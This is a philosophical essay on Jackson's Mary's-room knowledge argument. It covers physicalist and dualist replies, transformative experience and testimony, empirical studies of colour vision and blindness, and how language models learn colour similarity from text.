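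Most physicalists who accept that Mary gains knowledge say she has a new thought about a piece of reality she already knew. Moran says she comes to know a piece of reality for the first time, and he thinks his view has the advantage of letting physicalists agree with Jackson about this.

He gives three reasons for calling the facts in his second step physical. In some sense they consist in the facts that ground them, the narrowly physical facts explain them, and they have the same status as the facts of chemistry and biology, which physicalists readily count as physical. He claims only that, barring an accident like Swamp Mary's, Mary lacks the concept she needs to know what red is like. He doesn't have to claim that she could know this only by seeing red.

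One objection to the comparison with biology is that Mary apparently can't deduce what red is like, whereas many philosophers think that a perfect reasoner could deduce all of biology from physics. Moran borrows one reply from Jonathan Schaffer. Most people believe that two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, arranged as they are in water, make up a further object, a molecule. Some philosophers believe that there are only the atoms. Even if these philosophers are wrong, they don't contradict themselves, so nobody could refute them by reasoning from the facts about the atoms alone. Schaffer concludes that nobody can deduce even the facts of chemistry from the fundamental facts.

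This gap seems much smaller than Mary's. The philosophers who deny that there are molecules can still predict everything the atoms will do and have nothing left to find out about water, whereas Mary apparently has something to find out about red.

Moran's other reply is that Mary lacks both a phenomenal concept and knowledge of the laws that specify which physical facts ground which experiences. But Broad, who rejected mechanism, also believed in laws connecting particles with smells that nobody could work out from physics. Moran can say that his laws specify what experiences consist in, not merely which brain states regularly produce them. This difference is harder to see if, as he has argued elsewhere, physical facts can ground an experience without making it necessary. Zombies would then be possible, as dualists say they are.

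The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chalmers's suggestion for avoiding much of the dispute over words. If philosophers use "physical" only for the narrowly physical facts, then the facts of biology are not physical either, and non-physical facts are no threat to physicalism. Philosophers can then ask whether the narrowly physical facts necessitate what it is like to see red. If those facts don't, Jackson was right that physicalism is false, and only his terminology was wrong.

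### From what Mary cannot deduce to what exists

Physicalists often say that physical facts necessitate facts about experience even though nobody can deduce the second from the first. Their model is water, which is necessarily H2O, though chemists had to discover that it is H2O. Jackson attacked this model in 1995. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H2O does. But the full physical story also includes the fact that H2O is the clear, almost tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and oceans and that people call "water", and with this added, anyone can deduce the conclusion. Jackson inferred that if physicalism is true, a rich enough physical story should also let people deduce every fact about the mind.

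Chalmers has defended the same inference at greater length, and he accepts the dualism that follows if Mary can't deduce what red is like. In his naturalistic dualism, the properties of experiences are non-physical, but laws connect them with physical processes, whether only in brains or also in machines. The physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts reply that the example of water doesn't generalise, because people think of their own experiences in an unusual way. Jackson's example at least shows that physicalists can't simply cite water as an example of what they need.

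Bradford Saad argued in 2016 that some dualists face a version of Mary's problem too. These dualists add facts about qualities, such as colours, to the physical facts. Saad claimed that someone who knew all the facts of both kinds still couldn't work out the truths about people's *awareness* of the qualities. If he is right, these dualists have left something out, just as physicalists have.

Alter now defends the knowledge argument, though he prefers a different conclusion from Chalmers's dualism. He thinks that all physical information is about structure, and that if Mary can't deduce what seeing red is like from it, structural facts don't necessitate experience. In *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023), he concludes that the argument refutes all standard versions of physicalism and, with some further assumptions, leads to Russellian monism.

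Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, is the view that certain intrinsic properties both constitute consciousness and underlie the properties that physics describes, such as mass and charge. Physicists describe an electron's charge by what it does, for example how strongly it attracts or repels other particles. They don't describe the electron's intrinsic properties, meaning what it is like in itself. Some Russellian monists think these properties are simple experiences, while others think they are "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences themselves but can combine to form them.

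On this view, Mary knew how every particle in a brain behaves, but she couldn't learn from her lectures what underlies that behaviour. One could call this a form of physicalism, since the missing properties belong to ordinary matter. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes consciousness, or whatever consciousness is made of, at least as fundamental as anything in physics. This sounds like what defenders of the knowledge argument would want to establish.

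Much depends on Alter's further assumptions. Mary doesn't know what red looks like, and physicists don't know what electrons are like in themselves. But these could be two separate gaps in what science describes, and Mary's story gives no reason to think that the same properties would fill both.

### If the look of red causes nothing

Suppose that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause and no separate, non-physical cause. Then if the look of red is non-physical, it has no physical effects. When Mary sees a tomato and says "So that is what it is like", nerve cells and muscles fully account for the movements of her mouth. Jackson accepted this consequence, known as epiphenomenalism, in 1982.

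In 1989 the philosopher Michael Watkins objected that Jackson couldn't consistently say both that Mary comes to know something because she has an experience with a new quality and that this quality has no effects. If it has no effects, it can't have caused her knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Jackson denied only that qualia have physical effects, so the look of red could still cause Mary's knowledge if that knowledge is non-physical. Yujin Nagasawa has argued that knowledge of one's own experience may not need to be caused by that experience, even if knowledge of tomatoes has to be caused by tomatoes.

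These replies may defend the claim that Mary has knowledge of the quality, but they don't explain what she says about it. On Jackson's view, her brain would have produced the same words even if the quality had been absent. On the same view, qualia played no part in causing Jackson to write his articles defending them. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and the Encyclopedia describes it as a real problem for every non-physicalist theory of consciousness.

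On Chalmers's account, the concept Mary forms while attending to her experience includes the quality of that experience, so her belief can be about the look of red without being caused by it. This explains how her belief could be true and justified, though she would still have said the same thing without that quality.

Epiphenomenalism also conflicts with ordinary explanations of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that people who know how pain feels can explain why people tend to avoid it, and that physical knowledge can't provide this kind of explanation. She takes this as further evidence that facts about experience are distinct from physical facts. But the explanation is correct only if the feeling of pain affects what people do, so a dualist who accepts it has a good reason to reject epiphenomenalism.

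The knowledge argument doesn't force dualists to be epiphenomenalists. They can say that experiences affect the brain if they deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Russellian monists hope to avoid this choice, because the properties that make up experience might have their effects through the mass and charge they underlie.

Coleman and Alter discuss challenges to this hope from Howell and Amy Kind in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*. Howell adapts Jaegwon Kim's argument against non-physical causes. An electron, for example, would presumably behave the same way whatever intrinsic property underlay its charge, as long as the charge was the same. If so, it is hard to see how the particular look of red could make a difference to what Mary does.

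### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually found the problem about knowledge decisive. In 1995 he argued that nobody could know about qualia if qualia had no effects, and concluded that something must be wrong with the knowledge argument. He explained more fully what was wrong in papers published in 2003 and 2007.

Jackson later adopted representationalism, the view that what an experience is like is wholly a matter of what it represents. People who say that Mary learns that seeing red is like *this* assume that "this" refers to a quality of her experience, and Jackson now says that there is no such quality. He ended up agreeing with Nemirow and Lewis that Mary gains abilities, but he wrote that he could not see how anyone could have known they were right "without going via representationalism".

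According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear why representationalism should lead Jackson to the ability hypothesis, since he could simply have said that Mary only seems to learn something. More seriously, Alter doubts that physicalists can explain the special, phenomenal way in which experiences represent things. Jackson admits that experiences represent things in this way, as he must, because someone can read that a tomato is red without the tomato looking any way to them. But he insists that physicalists can explain it.

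One could then restate the knowledge argument in Jackson's new terms. Mary knows everything physical about how visual systems represent tomatoes. Could she work out from this what it is like to represent a tomato as red in the phenomenal way? If she could, Jackson still has to show how she would do it.

Defenders of the knowledge argument therefore don't all have to follow Jackson in rejecting it. He rejected it because he came to think that qualia must have effects, and he assumed that nothing non-physical affects the brain. That assumption is reasonable, but a dualist who thinks that experiences do affect the brain can reject epiphenomenalism, as Jackson does, and keep the argument.

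Jackson has kept to his new position. He defended representationalism about colour experience against the knowledge argument in a 2019 chapter. He also criticised Alter's book, and Alter answers him in *Replies to Howell, Jackson, Kind, and Montero*. Moran points out that it is unclear whether Jackson ever gave up the other half of his original view, that physicalism would be false if Mary did learn something genuinely new.

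## Choosing, understanding others and learning from testimony

Most people who wonder what an experience is like want to decide whether to have it themselves, or to understand someone who has had it. They have no interest in physicalism. They care about how much they can find out beforehand, whether or not Mary learns a new kind of fact.

### Ordinary Mary

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choice using a character called "ordinary Mary", who has also lived in a black and white room but knows only as much about brains and colours as most people do. Kind quotes Paul's description of her as being in "a special kind of epistemic poverty". If someone asked ordinary Mary whether she wanted to see colours, she would naturally try to imagine seeing them and ask herself how much she would like it, but she has no experience of colour to help her imagine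 it.

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is of a new kind that people have to go through to know what it is like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what people most care about or how they define themselves. Fully transformative experiences are both. Her examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a child, as well as the fanciful case of becoming a vampire.

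Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reconstructs the main part of her argument. Applied to having a child, it runs:

1. People can know what it is like to have a child only if they have had one.
2. They can approximately determine the value, for them, of what it is like to have a child only if they know what it is like.
3. So they can approximately determine this value only if they have had a child.

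It follows that childless people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by comparing what the two lives would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul also applies this to people who decide not to have children because of how they imagine parenthood. Her argument doesn't affect people who choose for other reasons, such as having promised their parents a grandchild.

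### A choice with one number missing

One of Paul's examples is a blind saxophonist who has a single chance to have surgery that would let him see. Suppose he rates possible futures from 0 to 100. He gives his present life 60. The operation has an 80 per cent chance of working, and if it fails he will still be blind and will have lost months of playing, which he rates at 40. Call the value of life with sight *v*. Standard decision theory tells him to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the higher total:

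- Refusing the operation: 60
- Having the operation: (0.8 × *v*) + (0.2 × 40) = 0.8*v* + 8

He should have the operation if *v* is more than 65. His surgeons can tell him the probabilities, and he knows enough about his own life to assign the values 60 and 40. He would normally estimate *v* by imagining life with sight, but he can't imagine seeing.

He could ask other people instead. Suppose he finds ten people who had the operation after a lifetime of blindness, and seven rate their new lives at 90 while three rate theirs at 30. The average is 72, which makes the operation worth 65.6, so he should have it.

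The average doesn't show that the operation is worth 80 to him if he would react like the seven but only 32 if he would react like the three. He can still use decision theory by treating the two reactions as separate outcomes with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, which again gives 65.6.

Paul is dissatisfied with this for two reasons. One is that other people can tell the saxophonist what seeing is like for them, but not what it will be like for him. She thinks people should listen to experts and friends but are also expected to weigh this advice from their own point of view, which he can't do. The other is that even if he knew exactly how likely he was to be happy, he wouldn't know what sort of life he was choosing.

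Her other reason is that the experience may have changed the people he asks. In her vampire story, everyone Dracula has bitten recommends becoming a vampire, but perhaps the bite has changed what they want. Similarly, the seven satisfied patients may be judging their lives by standards they acquired after the operation. Knowing what the experience is like wouldn't solve this problem. Someone who knew exactly how it feels to be a vampire would still have to decide whether to go by present preferences or future ones.

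So Paul has shown that the saxophonist can't choose the way people like to think they make such choices, by imagining two future lives and seeing which they prefer. She hasn't ruled out that he could choose rationally in some other way.

### Whether people can imagine it after all

Several philosophers have replied that people can often imagine new experiences well enough to judge them. *The role of what it is like experiences in morality and rationality* (2013), a blog post, suggests that people who have loved and cared for other people's newborns know something about whether they would value having their own. The post adds that Paul could reply that loving one's own child may be as different from loving someone else's as seeing red is from seeing pink.

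Elizabeth Harman made a similar point about looking after her younger sister. According to Cath, Paul answered that this sounded like "alloparenting", a type of parenting, so Harman had already had the relevant experience. Cath replies that people can also learn from experiences that aren't parenting. Another problem with Paul's answer is that if bringing up a sister counts as parenting, many childless people already know what they need to know.

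Kind calls building up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones "imaginative scaffolding". Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can imagine hiking to one. Paul can accept this because the hike isn't a new *kind* of experience, but Kind doubts that Paul can say which experiences are new in kind. People who climb Everest often say it changed their lives, yet experienced climbers have used oxygen masks and ice axes before. Parental love may be new to first-time parents, but they have loved their own parents, their friends and perhaps their dogs.

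Kind also argues that imagining is a skill. Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle, says she tests each design in her imagination with different breeds and in different weather before anyone builds it. Kind suspects that most people who try to imagine parental love give up within minutes. When she presented her paper, a few audience members said they had seriously tried before having children, and all said they had got it pretty much right.

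This is weak evidence, because parents may remember their expectations as more accurate than they were. Grandin could also check what she had imagined by having her equipment built, while prospective parents have no such test before they choose. The Templeton Foundation reports that Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying parents before and after a birth to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. But parents who feel this way could still be wrong, because trying harder to imagine parenthood might have taught them the same thing.

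Kind concedes that colour may be an exception, although she isn't sure. In an example she borrows from Paul Churchland, an untrained listener hears a chord as an undivided sound, but trained musicians can imagine an unfamiliar chord if someone tells them the notes. If colour experiences have a similar structure that nobody has noticed, Mary might be able to build red from what she has already seen. Even if she can't, Kind thinks this would do little to support L. A. Paul's claims about everyday decisions, because having a child isn't like seeing colour for the first time.

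Cath objects instead that Paul's argument equivocates, because knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. The first premise is true only if it refers to the full knowledge that comes from having the experience, since childless people can learn something about parenthood from books, friends and similar experiences of their own. The second premise must then also refer to full knowledge, so it implies that people with any less could not even roughly judge the value of having a child.

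Cath doubts this, and gives the example of Stephanie, who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul would allow her to decide by imagining another holiday there. But what she imagines will be a poor copy of the real holiday, just as imagining a friend's face is a poor copy of seeing it. If a poor copy made from memories of Skye is good enough, one made from similar experiences could be too.

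Paul could answer that a few special feelings, such as awe on first touching one's newborn, largely determine the value of parenthood and are unlike anything that came before. Cath replies that many parents don't have all these feelings, and that the feelings have much in common with other kinds of love and concern. He agrees with Paul about the saxophonist, whose other senses give him too little to work with.

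This seems right, but Cath claims only that such imaginings could be good enough *in principle*. He mentions a 2022 paper by Mathony and Messerli, who drew on a meta-analysis of research into how well people predict their own happiness. They concluded that people are no worse at this when an experience is transformative, because their predictions are inaccurate either way. This counts against Paul's claim that transformative choices are special, but it gives us little reason to rely on imagination.

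### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution is that people should choose based on whether they want to discover what the experience is like. Bykvist (2015), in a review of her book, explains that they must assign this discovery a value that holds whether the experience is good or bad. The saxophonist might decide that finding out what it is like to see is worth 70 to him, however it turns out. If he substitutes 70 for *v*, the operation is worth 64, which is more than his present life.

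A person who has never seen can decide whether he wants to discover what seeing is like, so this does fill the gap left by his inability to imagine it. It is less clear that he should ignore whether he would enjoy seeing. Paul says that even suffering and hardship can have value, and that what matters may be the kind of person one becomes in response. But someone curious about being a vampire may not want to find out what it is like if that means regretting the choice for centuries. Prospective parents also have to consider the child, who gains very little from their discovering what parenthood is like.

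### What other people can pass on

Karl Marlantes, a veteran of the Vietnam War, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for people who had never been to war, including young people thinking of enlisting and the politicians who might send them. Cath uses the book to introduce a puzzle. People often say nobody can know what something is like without having been through it. But people also write books and make videos to tell others what it is like, and their audiences sometimes say they now know.

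Philosophers who work on such experiences face the same difficulty. When Fiona Woollard became pregnant, she was dissatisfied with most of what philosophers had written about abortion, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause*. She then found it hard to explain her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant.

On Cath's account, this knowledge includes Lewis's abilities as well as a true belief, and words can pass on the belief but not usually the abilities. If someone says without qualification that Nancy knows what war is like, listeners will therefore assume that she has been to one. But the knowledge also comes in degrees, as many other kinds do. A student who knows some of the reasons why the Roman Empire fell knows *in part* why it fell. Cath distinguishes three grades, here applied to war:

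- **Gold:** a veteran knows how war feels and thinks of the feeling by way of experiences of war.
- **Silver:** an ambulance officer has never been to war but has treated people in shock and seen terrible injuries. When she reads Marlantes, she can judge that war must feel partly like *this*.
- **Bronze:** someone with no similar experiences learns from books that war feels a certain way, but can't call the feeling to mind.

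This largely solves the puzzle. The veteran who says "You can't know" means gold knowledge, and the reader who says "Now I know what it was like for you" may have silver or bronze. A book alone can't give anyone silver knowledge, but the ambulance officer can learn from it which of her memories to use and how war would differ from them.

Cath admits that the grades are rough. One person with bronze knowledge may have studied only the fear and grief of soldiers, while another also knows about the elation some feel in combat. Someone who has seen a photograph of a room may be better able to imagine being in it than a regular visitor who can't form mental images.

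People who have had the same experience can differ in how well they know what it is like. In an example Cath takes from Andrew Lee, Ms Scarlet leaves a black and white room for five minutes a day to look at a hundred labelled chips, each a different shade of red. She then has to identify, without the labels, the experiences they give her. She does badly at first and improves with practice, so it is natural to say that she knows only approximately what seeing scarlet is like after five days, and may know exactly after a hundred days. By this standard, Mary still has a lot to learn about what seeing red is like after she sees her first tomato.

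In her room, Mary has as much bronze knowledge of red as physics can provide. If seeing red is atomic, and so shares no parts with the experiences she has had, she can't turn this into silver knowledge.

### Objections to claiming such knowledge

Many people find it arrogant to claim to know what someone else has been through. In 2017 an Australian charity held an event at which chief executives slept outdoors to raise money for homeless people, and some of them put on virtual reality headsets that simulated being homeless. Critics called it "tone deaf", pointing out that a chief executive knows the simulation will soon be over and can take off the headset at any time. Others object to such simulations in general because they can turn suffering into a game, and because nobody should need one to know that homeless people need help.

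The philosopher E. J. Ramirez argues that simulations fail for a deeper reason, which is that people's ideas about race, gender and class affect how they experience things. A simulation can therefore at best show its users what something would be like for *them*. Helen Ngo adds that a simulation may mislead its users. A white person who plays the victim of small racist slights may conclude that the slights aren't so bad, lacking the past experiences that make them feel quite different to a person of colour.

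Cath agrees that no simulation gives its users the other person's experience, and that some leave them with false beliefs. But he thinks people can still learn something from one, because a simulated experience may share some features with the real one. People can also be alike in some ways despite their differences. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why parents and veterans find it helpful to join groups of others like themselves.

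Another worry is that familiar experiences may combine in unfamiliar ways. Cath has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, but he has done both separately and thinks he has a good idea of what it would be like to do them together. He is much less confident that he knows what it would be like on psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken. If someone else's life changes familiar experiences as thoroughly as a drug would, he might learn very little about that life. He thinks this has to be settled case by case.

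The moral objections don't always favour claiming less understanding of other people's experiences. Cath gives the example of someone whose partner has a disability that affects much of their life together. This person ought to try to learn what living with the disability is like, even though they will often fail and never know it fully. Saying "I could never understand" might sound modest, but it could also be a way of not listening.

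People with partial knowledge struggle to judge how much they are missing. The ambulance officer can't compare the war she imagines with a real one, so she may not notice what she has left out or got wrong. A veteran can tell her some of it, so she has good reason to defer to veterans about war even after reading all their books.

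## People who lack colour vision or see a new colour

Some real people have been through part of Mary's story and can say what it was like. None of them knew every physical fact about colour vision, so anything they failed to know might have been a physical fact they had not yet learned.

### A vision scientist without colour vision

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian psychologist born in 1942, studied vision although he had never seen a colour. Most people have two kinds of light-sensitive cells in the retina: cones, which work in daylight and detect colour, and rods, which work in dim light. Nordby had complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which the cones are missing or have no measurable function. He saw only with his rods, in shades of grey, and bright light dazzled him.

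In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, Nordby says he knew the physics of colours and the physiology of colour receptors thoroughly, but that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He had also studied how artists used colours and what people took them to mean, but this didn't help either.

He was good at getting by without colour. As a child he was tired of people asking him to name the colours of their scarves and ties, so he memorised the colours of his own clothes and learned rules for guessing others. Very dark glass, for example, was usually cobalt blue. At about fourteen, he happened to look at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw its red pattern turn nearly white. He imagined fitting strips of coloured plastic behind the lenses of his glasses so that he could name any colour without asking. But when two colleagues spent a day testing whether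 he could guess the hue of a light, using any trick he could think of, he did no better than chance.

Nordby could use his salad bowl to pick out red *things* without knowing what red looks like. A supporter of the ability hypothesis can accept this, because the abilities Lewis describes are recognising and imagining the *experience* of red, and Nordby was only noticing changes in grey.

Nordby's testimony supports the claim that Mary doesn't know what red is like while she is in her room. Dennett would reply that Nordby knew a great deal but not everything. Nordby also doesn't describe trying and failing to work out what red looks like. Because he never gained colour vision, he couldn't say whether he had been missing a fact or only acquaintance with colours.

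He tells readers that his world looks roughly like a black and white film. It isn't obvious how he could know this. Colour pictures and black and white pictures usually look the same to him, but it doesn't follow that both look to him the way black and white pictures look to other people. His readers are therefore a little like Mary, because they can learn all about his eyes and still wonder what his greys are like.

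### What people born blind know about colours

Nordby could at least see light and dark. People who have been totally blind from birth have to learn about colours from what others say and write. Locke reported that one blind man thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, and philosophers have often supposed that blind people can't understand colour much better than that.

Psychologists have tested this by asking people how similar colours are. In a 1975 study, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper used all 36 pairs of nine colour names, such as red, gold and turquoise. They used a statistical method to map the names, placing those judged similar close together. The judgements of 14 sighted adults produced a circle, with the colours in the order of the spectrum and violet next to red. Those of six adults born blind produced only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool ones.

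Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, repeated the test with 16 students who had been born blind, 16 who had lost their sight at around 15, and 16 who could see. This time the students born blind produced a circle too. It differed from the sighted students' circle only in that gold was swapped with yellow and purple with violet. But the students born blind varied much more as individuals. The sighted group's map accounted for over half the variance in every sighted student's judgements, whereas the map for those born blind did so for only seven of the 16.

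Few of these students had been taught the colour circle. Ten said they hadn't thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel, and their combined answers produced as good a circle as those of the five who had. They remembered conversations about rubies and sunsets, and advice about what to wear. Marmor points out that ordinary language contains a lot of this information. People say "bluish green" but not "bluish yellow", and one dictionary describes yellow as somewhat less red than orange.

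Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, report that the totally blind people they tested all fell outside the normal range, though some of them overlapped with people whose colour vision is deficient. A person who, like Nordby, saw only with rods came close to normal. The most interesting result for Mary's case comes from people with ordinary colour blindness. Their similarity judgments produced the full colour circle when they judged colour names, but the circle collapsed along the line between red and green when they judged the colours themselves. They knew that red and green are very different, although reds and greens looked alike to them. So the same person can have two kinds of knowledge about how similar two colours are, one from language and one from looking, and the two can disagree.

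Knowing which colours are similar is still fairly shallow, so in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. They asked blind and sighted people what colour an object is, why it is that colour, and how likely two such objects are to be the same colour. One blind participant gave a wrong answer with sensible reasoning, saying that polar bears are black and that this helps them absorb heat and stay warm (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022). Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that blind participants sometimes disagreed with sighted ones about simple facts, such as that bananas are yellow, but judged in the same way whether two bananas would match and why. Barratt's summary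 for the British Psychological Society adds that they could make inferences about completely new objects from the kind of object each was.

This understanding has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Blind and sighted people also seem to store what they know about colour differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses a brain-scanning experiment in which people judged how similar colour words are. An area of the visual cortex encoded these similarities in sighted people, while areas related to language encoded them in blind people.

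These findings give Dennett some support, because philosophers who relied on their intuitions underestimated what people can learn about colour without seeing it. But he needs Mary to know what red looks like before her release, and these researchers didn't test that. People could know how colours relate to one another without knowing what they look like, just as someone can memorise the seating plan of a round table, and even understand why each guest sits where they do, without having met the guests. Marmor expected that if her blind students gained their sight, they wouldn't be able to point to the things that colour names refer to. They would then be like Marianna, choosing between her four slides.

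The students also learned about colours from sighted people's descriptions of how colours look, rather than by deducing them from physics. Jackson's argument doesn't cover this way of learning. Mary has heard these descriptions too, so the blind students' success doesn't show what she could work out from the physical facts alone.

### Patients who gained a little colour

To learn what happens when someone like Mary leaves her room, researchers need people who start to see colour as adults. Some people with achromatopsia have cones that don't work because of a fault in the gene CNGA3. Doctors have tried to repair the cones using a harmless virus to carry a working copy of the gene into the retina. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four patients who had received this treatment in one eye and could therefore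 compare what they saw with the treated and untreated eyes.

The patients didn't report a dramatic change, and standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision. But all of them kept saying that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before. This made sense, because rods respond very weakly to the long wavelengths of red light, so that is where working cones should make the most difference. McKyton and colleagues designed new tests to find out what had changed:

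- **Lightness:** different colours looked about as light or dark through the treated eye as through the untreated one, and a model based on rods alone predicted these judgements.
- **Detection:** the patients could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye.
- **Search:** the patients took a long time to find a coloured item among others, and longer still when there were more items. The colour was there for them to find, but it didn't stand out.

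According to Eyes On Eyecare (2023), the patients said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background". One of them told McKyton that red seemed to be on a different level from the screen, and "like a different dimension", according to Drug Discovery News.

Like Mary, the patients met a new quality. They had no name for it and borrowed words for light and space. People who disagree about Mary can all accept this description. A dualist will say that the patients learned a new fact about experience, and Conee will say that they became acquainted with a quality. Lewis can say that they gained an ability, since they could now detect colours with one eye. The new experience and the new ability came together, so we can't tell from the study whether the patients' new knowledge consisted in the experience or the ability. A patient who noticed that red looked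 different but could do nothing new as a result would be a problem for Lewis. These patients seemed to be like that until McKyton and colleagues gave them tests that revealed the new ability.

The patients had not learned a complete science of colour before treatment, so even Dennett would expect them to be surprised. They probably still don't know what red is like for other people. McKyton and colleagues conclude that the patients' colour perception is very limited and differs from ordinary colour vision. ScienceAlert suggests that active rods may interfere with signals from the repaired cones. The patients' brains had also developed without colour, which may be another reason. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers tested them one to three years after treatment and found little sign that their brains had adapted. A real woman who had grown up in Jackson's room might have the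 same trouble and find her first sight of a tomato disappointing. This does not harm Jackson's argument, because he can stipulate that Mary's visual system is normal.

Other trials have not yet provided a better test. In a trial of gene therapy for faults in a related gene, CNGB3, six of 23 participants showed some improvement in colour vision, according to *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*. A later review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, reports that the trial found no consistent sign that the treatment works.

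### A colour outside the normal range

Five people have seen a colour that no ordinary light can produce. People normally have three kinds of cone, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. The range of the M cones lies between the other two and overlaps with them, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates some of the others. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a device called Oz, designed to stimulate M cones alone. The researchers first mapped and classified one to two thousand cones in each subject's retina. While the subject looked at a fixed point, they tracked the eye's tiny movements and fired 100,000 pulses of laser light per second, aiming only at the M cones. The subject saw a small square of colour, which the researchers named "olo".

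In colour-matching experiments, people turn dials until two patches look the same. When subjects tried to match olo with the purest blue-green laser light, they always had to dilute olo with white first. Olo was therefore more saturated (further from grey) than any colour in the normal range. The subjects gave its saturation the top rating of 4, and gave the matching laser light an average of 2.9. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the subjects saw little more than the laser's ordinary colour.

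Olo is a new colour in the sense that no lamp, paint or screen can match it. But the subjects described it with familiar words such as "teal" and "green, a little blue", which suggests they saw a stronger version of a hue they already knew. Fong and colleagues caution that hue can shift as saturation changes, so the hue of undiluted olo may not be exactly that of its best match. They also estimate that about two-thirds of the light leaked into neighbouring cones, in which case nobody has yet seen what pure stimulation of M cones looks like.

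Someone who has seen pale teal and strong teal can probably form some idea of a still stronger teal. Olo is therefore closer to Hume's missing shade of blue, or to the hyperbolic orange in Mandik's example, than to the extra colour that Jackson's Fred sees, which is a separate hue rather than just a stronger red.

In one respect, though, the olo subjects are more like Mary than Nordby or the patients are. Three of the five coauthored the study, and knew from theory, before they saw olo, that it should lie outside the normal range and roughly how stray light would pull it back. A philosopher would want to ask whether they learned anything more when they saw it. Fong and colleagues asked their subjects to match the colour, name its hue, rate its saturation, and say how a red line was tilted or which way a red dot was rotating on an olo background, but none of these tasks answers that question.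 These scientists had also been looking at blue-green things all their lives, so even if they weren't surprised by olo, this would tell us little about a woman who had seen only grey.

Fong and colleagues suggest a further use for Oz that would come much closer to Fred's case. Oz could in principle send a person's brain the signals it would receive if some of their cones contained a different pigment. This might give someone with red-green colour blindness full colour vision, or give someone with normal vision a fourth type of signal. Scientists have already used gene therapy to give adult squirrel monkeys a third type of cone. The monkeys then behaved as if they could distinguish more colours, but they couldn't tell anyone what the colours were like.

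If this worked and the person reported a new hue, it would be much like the transplant of Fred's optical system, and other people would probably be as excited as Jackson predicted. But physicalists who think Mary gains an ability or an acquaintance predict the same excitement. Testing the non-deducibility claim would require a subject who already knew all the physics and had seriously tried to deduce the new hue. Even if she then cried "So that's what it's like!", Dennett could reply that she hadn't known enough or hadn't reasoned well enough, and no experiment could rule that out without a complete physics to teach her.

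## What the argument implies for machines that process colour

Some computer programs have learned about colour only from text, and people often compare them with Mary. The comparison mixes two questions. One is whether a system has colour experience, meaning that there is something it is like for the system to process colour. The other is whether the system knows what colour experience is like.

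The answers can differ. A baby may be in pain without knowing anything about pain, and a machine might similarly have colour experiences without any beliefs about them. Conversely, Swamp Mary seems to know what red is like although she has never seen it. A machine might also know what its own colour experiences are like but be wrong about human ones, as Marianna is while she thinks the sky looks like the red slide.

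Three kinds of system need separate treatment. The first, a large language model, is a program trained to predict how a text continues. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), it turns each word into a long list of numbers, repeatedly adjusts the list to account for the earlier words, and calculates which word is likely to come next. In its pure form it receives only text. The second, a vision system, receives pixel values, which are numbers giving the colour at each point of an image. The third, such as Dennett's RoboMary, can inspect and alter its own colour processing.

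### What text teaches about colour

Text contains exact information about colours. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* that web page code specifies colours with hex codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red, and that these codes often appear near sentences about what the page shows. A model can therefore learn about shades that have no names.

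*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much models had learned from such material. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, spoken consonants, tastes and timbres. The models received only text, so each colour was given as a hex code. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and calculated the correlation between these averages and people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together exactly.

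For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.84 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. GPT-3.5 had the best results for loudness (0.89), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42). The human colour ratings came from earlier research, which the models might have encountered in training, but the pitch and consonant ratings were new. When the researchers mapped GPT-4's colour ratings, placing similar colours close together, they got the familiar colour wheel. Marmor's students, who had been blind from birth, had produced nearly the same circle.

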